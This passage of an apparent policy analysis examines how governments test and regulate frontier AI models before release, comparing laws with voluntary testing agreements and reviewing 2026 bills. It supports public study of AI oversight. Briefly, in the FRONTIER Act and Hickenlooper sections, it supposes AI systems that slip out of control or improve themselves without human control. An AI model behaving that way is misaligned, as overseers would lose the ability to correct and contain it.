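In Europe, the Commission should already know that the model exists, but the developer has no clear duty to report the new finding at once, because the finding isn't an incident. The developer must assess and reduce the risk. Under the Code, it must also stop if the risk is above the level it has set for itself, and describe the danger in the report due by launch. The AI Office might therefore not learn about the problem until launch day. If the office heard earlier, it could ask for documents and perhaps for access, though two weeks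 leaves little time to consult the board, issue a request and run a serious test. The Commission could keep the model off the EU market if the developer seemed to be breaking the act by launching without proper safeguards, but the developer could still launch elsewhere.

California's officials might not hear about the finding before 15 January. It doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and a summary about internal use could be weeks away. The company must follow its own framework and summarise its risk assessment by launch, but officials have no right to test the model. If the company launches when its framework rules that out, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. The attorney general might also ask a court to block the launch under California's older law against unlawful business practices, but would first need to know about it. The most likely source may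 be an employee who uses the whistleblower protections.

New York gives its officials little more power. The 72-hour deadline applies only after an incident, and the new office has no right to test the model or stop the launch. The developer must have a current disclosure statement, but the statement does not cover pathogens.

At the federal level, the developer doesn't have to tell anyone, but CAISI may already be testing the model with its safeguards off. Its testers could bring in biological weapons experts with security clearances and help the developer check its fixes before launch. The voluntary framework is less suited to this case because the order behind it calls for measuring hacking ability. Neither arrangement lets officials stop the release. The Commerce Department could try using the export controls it used against Anthropic in June 2026, although their legality is doubtful.

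UK AISI would be in much the same position as CAISI, except that its department has not used such powers. It has tested biological safeguards for months at a time, so it could probably make good use of two weeks. It could tell the developer and ministers that the safeguards were inadequate, but the developer would make the final decision.

If the developer had no agreements and preferred to keep quiet, CAISI and UK AISI would probably see the model only after launch. California and New York would still require a report by launch day, and the EU's duties would still apply. If the developer kept the model for its own researchers, the two states would eventually receive summaries of any risk assessment it had made, but CAISI and UK AISI would have no right to be told about the model.

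### Compulsion and consent

Statutes work better than bilateral agreements for companies that don't want to cooperate. They also close some of the gaps that developers found in their voluntary promises. California's act has no exception for releases labeled experimental, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was. It also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whatever its developer calls it.

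The California and New York laws mostly enforce promises that companies write for themselves, often in loose terms. A company that promises to consider a pause and then decides against one has followed its framework. The threat of a fine could encourage lawyers to remove the firmer commitments, although having to publish and justify the changes would make this more embarrassing.

The agreements are much better than the state laws for finding out what a new model can do before release. California and New York can compel a developer to describe its tests, but no state official can repeat them. The agreements let institutes run their own tests, though only while the developer allows it and the White House doesn't object.

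On paper, the EU combines a legal right to extensive access with a practice of talking to developers first. But it is unclear how far that right applies before a model's launch, and few people are available to use it. UK AISI has spent three years learning how to test frontier models, and a regulation can't quickly give the AI Office that experience.

The state laws and the agreements can also support each other. California requires a large developer's launch report to describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, so a company that skipped its usual government test would have to leave the test out of the report or explain its absence. But the act doesn't require the company to name the evaluators, so it could comply by mentioning a private firm and omitting the institute.

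## Whether agreements lead to legislation or delay it

Britain and the United States both made agreements with AI developers before they had any national law on frontier models, and neither has passed one since. People disagree about whether the agreements make such a law more or less likely.

On the hopeful view, agreements prepare governments for later legislation. A legal duty to submit models for testing achieves little if officials can't test them well, and in 2023 they mostly couldn't. Under agreements, UK AISI and CAISI have hired specialists, learned which versions of a model to ask for, and persuaded companies to show them documents that outsiders rarely see. Lawmakers can also learn which duties companies accept easily and which they avoid before writing any into law.

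Sceptics argue that agreements remove the reason for a law. Passing a bill takes time and political favours, and a minister who can point to a signed memorandum has less need to pursue one. The companies also help write the agreements, so a later law may start from terms they chose.

An agreement can both delay legislation and lead to it. The European carmakers' agreement delayed regulation for about ten years, but its failure also gave the European Commission a strong case for a law.

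### The threat behind a voluntary agreement

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli studied this kind of bargain in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator asks a polluting firm to cut its emissions voluntarily, and both know that the legislature may otherwise impose cuts by law. The firm has to choose between a cost it will certainly bear and a larger one it may escape. It accepts the voluntary effort if

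C ≤ p × L

where C is the cost of the voluntary effort, p is the probability of a law, and L is the cost of complying with that law.

The regulator likewise compares the agreement's benefits with the law's benefits multiplied by the probability that the law passes, so it will settle for less than the law would require. The firm may also find voluntary effort cheaper, because it can choose its own methods. Both sides therefore prefer a range of possible deals to waiting for the legislature, and their bargaining power determines which deal they reach.

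In an AI example with invented figures, a law would require ten weeks of government access before each release, costing the developer $10 million a week, or $100 million in total. Under an agreement, the developer could schedule the tests more conveniently, so each week would cost it only $8 million. Every week of access is worth the same to the government.

| Probability of a law | Most the developer would spend | Longest access it would offer | Shortest access the government would accept |
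|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $80 million | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 50% | $50 million | 6¼ weeks | 5 weeks |
| 20% | $20 million | 2½ weeks | 2 weeks |

If the probability of a law falls from 80% to 20%, the most access the government can get falls from ten weeks to two and a half, even though the models are just as dangerous.

The table assumes that the developer keeps its promise. Under a non-binding memorandum, it could promise eight weeks while a law looked likely, then recalculate after an election and deliver only two. Signing the memorandum could also make a law less likely, if legislators concluded that they no longer needed one.

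A 5% chance of a law that would cost a developer $2 billion justifies $100 million of voluntary effort, so even a bill with poor prospects can influence a company if it is severe enough. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report of one such proposal, a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

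Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI. Segerson and Miceli assume a regulator who gains from the threat of a law and would like the law's benefits. President Trump, however, opposed regulation while negotiating the Accord, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted two weeks before he signed it. He can hardly threaten companies with a law he would probably veto, although his administration's use of export controls shows that it can threaten them in other ways.

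The firm in the model wants to avoid the law, but some AI companies have asked for one. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their increasingly urgent warnings meeting "political intransigence" in Washington. A federal law could also save a developer money overall if it replaced a growing number of state laws. A developer that expects to save money this way has no reason to volunteer anything to prevent the federal law.

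There are also several frontier developers, so each would prefer its competitors to make the effort. If Congress decides a law is unnecessary because Anthropic behaves well, xAI benefits without doing anything. The quality of access is also harder to measure than its length, and ten weeks with an outdated version of a model may be less useful than one week with the final version.

The probability of a law could change suddenly. Democratic Senator Brian Schatz said in September that if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the November elections, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. After such an event, a developer that had based its voluntary effort on the previous month's politics would have done far too little.

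### Congress before the Accord

Two years after the first American testing agreements, the Congressional Research Service was still presenting Congress with the choice between keeping testing voluntary and requiring it for some models. Members had proposed several ways to require more.

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would make frontier developers publish safety reports before deploying new models, report accidents to CAISI and submit to audits by CAISI-licensed private bodies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Violations would cost $1 million each. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported.

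The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. Semafor called the order "another wrench in the works" for a deal in Congress. This is some evidence that a voluntary scheme can get in the way of a law, but in the same article Semafor also blamed a crowded agenda and noted that Republicans had disagreed a year earlier about overriding state laws.

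The two sponsors still produced a more detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after the order. It sorts developers by size. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. This definition would cover some companies that spend heavily but earn too little to count as large in California. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.

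Developers that have spent $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also face an assessment by a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and independent of the AI industry. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report faults that ordinary auditors don't always have, because auditors depend on their clients for repeat business.

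The bill would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders if a catastrophic risk were imminent, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). It also counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, so it might cover break-ins like those of summer 2026, many of which apparently fell outside California's law.

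The FRONTIER Act offers some support for the view that agreements lead to legislation, because its central duty began as a voluntary promise. Companies pledged at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, California and New York made frameworks compulsory, and the bill would do the same nationally. But the bill would also require developers to build "widely-accepted" industry practices into their frameworks, so companies' existing practices would set part of the standard. Commerce officials could demand more through minimum requirements, which they would have 180 days to write.

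Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed direct government access instead. His Secure AI Act, also from July, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model, with the weights and software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The bill covers models that are, or could be modified to become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). A developer that reached that level with less computing power would still have to comply.

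Warner's bill would require developers to provide access for testing but not to act on the results. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that a developer could release its model without approval and ignore the agency's advice, and that the bill doesn't cover what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. UK AISI's unfinished tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that testing would often overrun. Fines for withholding access would start at $100,000 a day, which might not deter a company with $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day.

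### The day of the Accord

On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass a tougher bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would create a safety board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those that posed an imminent threat to national security.

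Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected to the bill because he thought it gave the board and the department too much power. He wanted a role for independent judges and a federal standard that dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026) reports that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill.

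The same day, Trump and the company leaders signed the Accord, which includes the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". The line sets no date for a law and no condition that would trigger one, such as a company missing a deadline. Supporters of legislation can quote it as a concession, but it commits nobody to supporting a bill.

The Accord did not cause the deadlock in the Senate. Cruz was also negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that those talks had already stalled. Unanimous consent was unlikely for any contested bill, and Warner's bill did not yet have a number. Cruz's stated objections concerned who should hold power over AI companies, a dispute that would have existed without the Accord.

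Better evidence that voluntary promises can weaken the case for a law comes from the House. After the White House meeting, the Speaker, Mike Johnson, promoted the industry's "statement of principles" but did not commit to legislation. He had other reasons for caution, including Trump's views. But he used the companies' promises to answer people who wanted regulation, much as the sceptics would expect.

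Not every Republican concluded from the Accord that Congress could leave the matter alone. That same day, Senator Thom Tillis described talks with the industry about self-imposed rules as a way of "getting the process started", and Senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory national security tests before release.

The sceptics have a stronger case on who writes the terms. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework in late July and submitted edits. A White House official said the administration was talking to many more companies. King & Spalding reported that leading AI companies had proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, and that the Treasury secretary had discussed the idea with the industry.

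Companies also lobby on bills, sometimes in private. Semafor found that frontier developers and advocacy groups were commenting on the unpublished draft of the bill Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticised the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, for doing much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023. But a bill has to become public before it can bind anyone, so critics get a chance to attack any concessions the companies have won. The voluntary framework came into use without that public stage.

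### Prospects after the elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. In exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cited, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. In early October, days after the Accord, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) had already described industry leaders as bracing for a Democratic Congress.

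Senate Democrats then began competing over who had the better plan. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for majority leader to have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation", with support for outside evaluation and clear rules to hold companies accountable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026).

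A law is more likely than it was in September, but still far from certain. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats would therefore need either many Republican votes or the president's consent. To get either, they may have to accept a provision overriding state laws, like the one in the June draft. A weak federal standard could then leave developers with fewer duties than they now have in California.

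The Accord's signatories agreed to their first deadlines on 3 December, a month after the elections. Segerson and Miceli's model predicts this, since a higher probability of a law should produce more voluntary effort. But Trump's task force had been working on the Accord since October, and the companies were dealing with a long series of embarrassing incidents, so the timing only weakly supports the model.

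State laws are the clearest evidence that agreements needn't prevent legislation. California and New York both legislated after the first American testing agreements, and Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Legislators in these states had no agreements of their own to protect. In Congress, the argument over whether to override those state laws has probably delayed a federal law more than the voluntary agreements have.

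### Britain's postponed promise

British ministers said early on that voluntary commitments would lead to a law. In February 2024, Rishi Sunak's government wrote that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once it understood the risks better. In its election manifesto that June, Labour went further and promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

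Labour won the election in July 2024. That month's King's Speech, which set out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not announce a bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within the next year. The law would make the developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn UK AISI into a more independent body.

The government did not introduce a bill that year. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding back because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed it until a later session of Parliament. He left the post in September. As of early December 2026, Britain still had no law binding frontier developers to their commitments.

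The UK government signed its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind during 2025, while the AI bill was being delayed. The timing is consistent with the view that agreements delay legislation, but the reported reasons for the delay were American politics, investment and copyright. The agreements more likely made the delay easier than caused it, because UK AISI was getting most of the models it wanted and ministers could postpone the bill without losing the tests.

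Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 made this less reassuring, but the law Labour promised might not have helped. Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations, so a duty that applied only to models offered in Britain would not have covered it.

Britain's experience also weakens the case that agreements lead to legislation. UK AISI has money, experienced testers and working relationships with the leading developers, so the government has done most of the preparation that a law would need. It still hasn't legislated, which suggests that a lack of expertise was never the main obstacle.

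### Mixed designs

One modest option between a purely voluntary system and a full licensing law is to establish CAISI by statute and leave testing voluntary. The Great American AI Act draft includes text from an older bipartisan bill that would give CAISI a statutory basis and a director appointed by the commerce secretary (DLA Piper, 2026).

This would make CAISI harder to close but would not stop developers or the White House from cutting off its access to models. UK AISI had plenty of money and staff when it lost access to Mythos 5.1. Passing such a law could also use up the political support for a stronger one, because members of Congress could tell voters that they had dealt with AI testing.

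Another design is a statute that requires, say, 30 days of access before release but exempts any developer with a published agreement that meets minimum terms. Most companies would probably sign, because they could then negotiate the details. In the invented example above, the probability that a developer that refuses will face a legal duty rises to 100% and stays there after an election. The developer would then offer up to twelve and a half weeks of access to avoid the ten weeks required by statute, so the agreement could be better for both sides than the statutory duty.

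Australia has tried something similar with online platforms, and its experience shows that a duty held in reserve works only as long as companies expect the government to impose it. Under a 2021 law, the treasurer could force a platform into arbitration over payments to news publishers if it hadn't made enough deals with them. Google and Facebook made deals, and the treasurer didn't use the power. But in March 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals, and the government proposed a new charge on platforms instead of using its existing power.

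For AI, the harder problem is deciding when a developer has declined to cooperate, because few would refuse openly. A developer might sign the agreement and then deliver an early version of its model, or provide too little computing power for a proper test. To catch this, the law would need to specify versions, dates and resources. Legislators would then have written most of an ordinary testing statute, including the technical details that agreements were supposed to keep flexible.

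A third proposal would keep the American review voluntary and make it more credible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

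The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would describe an organisation's function, so that a power company or hospital could tell whether it qualified. Publishing them would address some of the concerns about political favouritism, and the administration could do it without Congress.

An extra assessor would take up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days, a drawback that the federation acknowledges but considers manageable. The federation's claim that the centres are independent is more doubtful. They don't need the developers' money, but the Defense Department would choose them under the proposal, and they already work for the agencies that set the benchmark. The National Security Agency is part of that department, so a centre that told the agency its threshold was wrong would be criticising part of its own main customer. Because the benchmark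 is classified, the public might never learn of the criticism.
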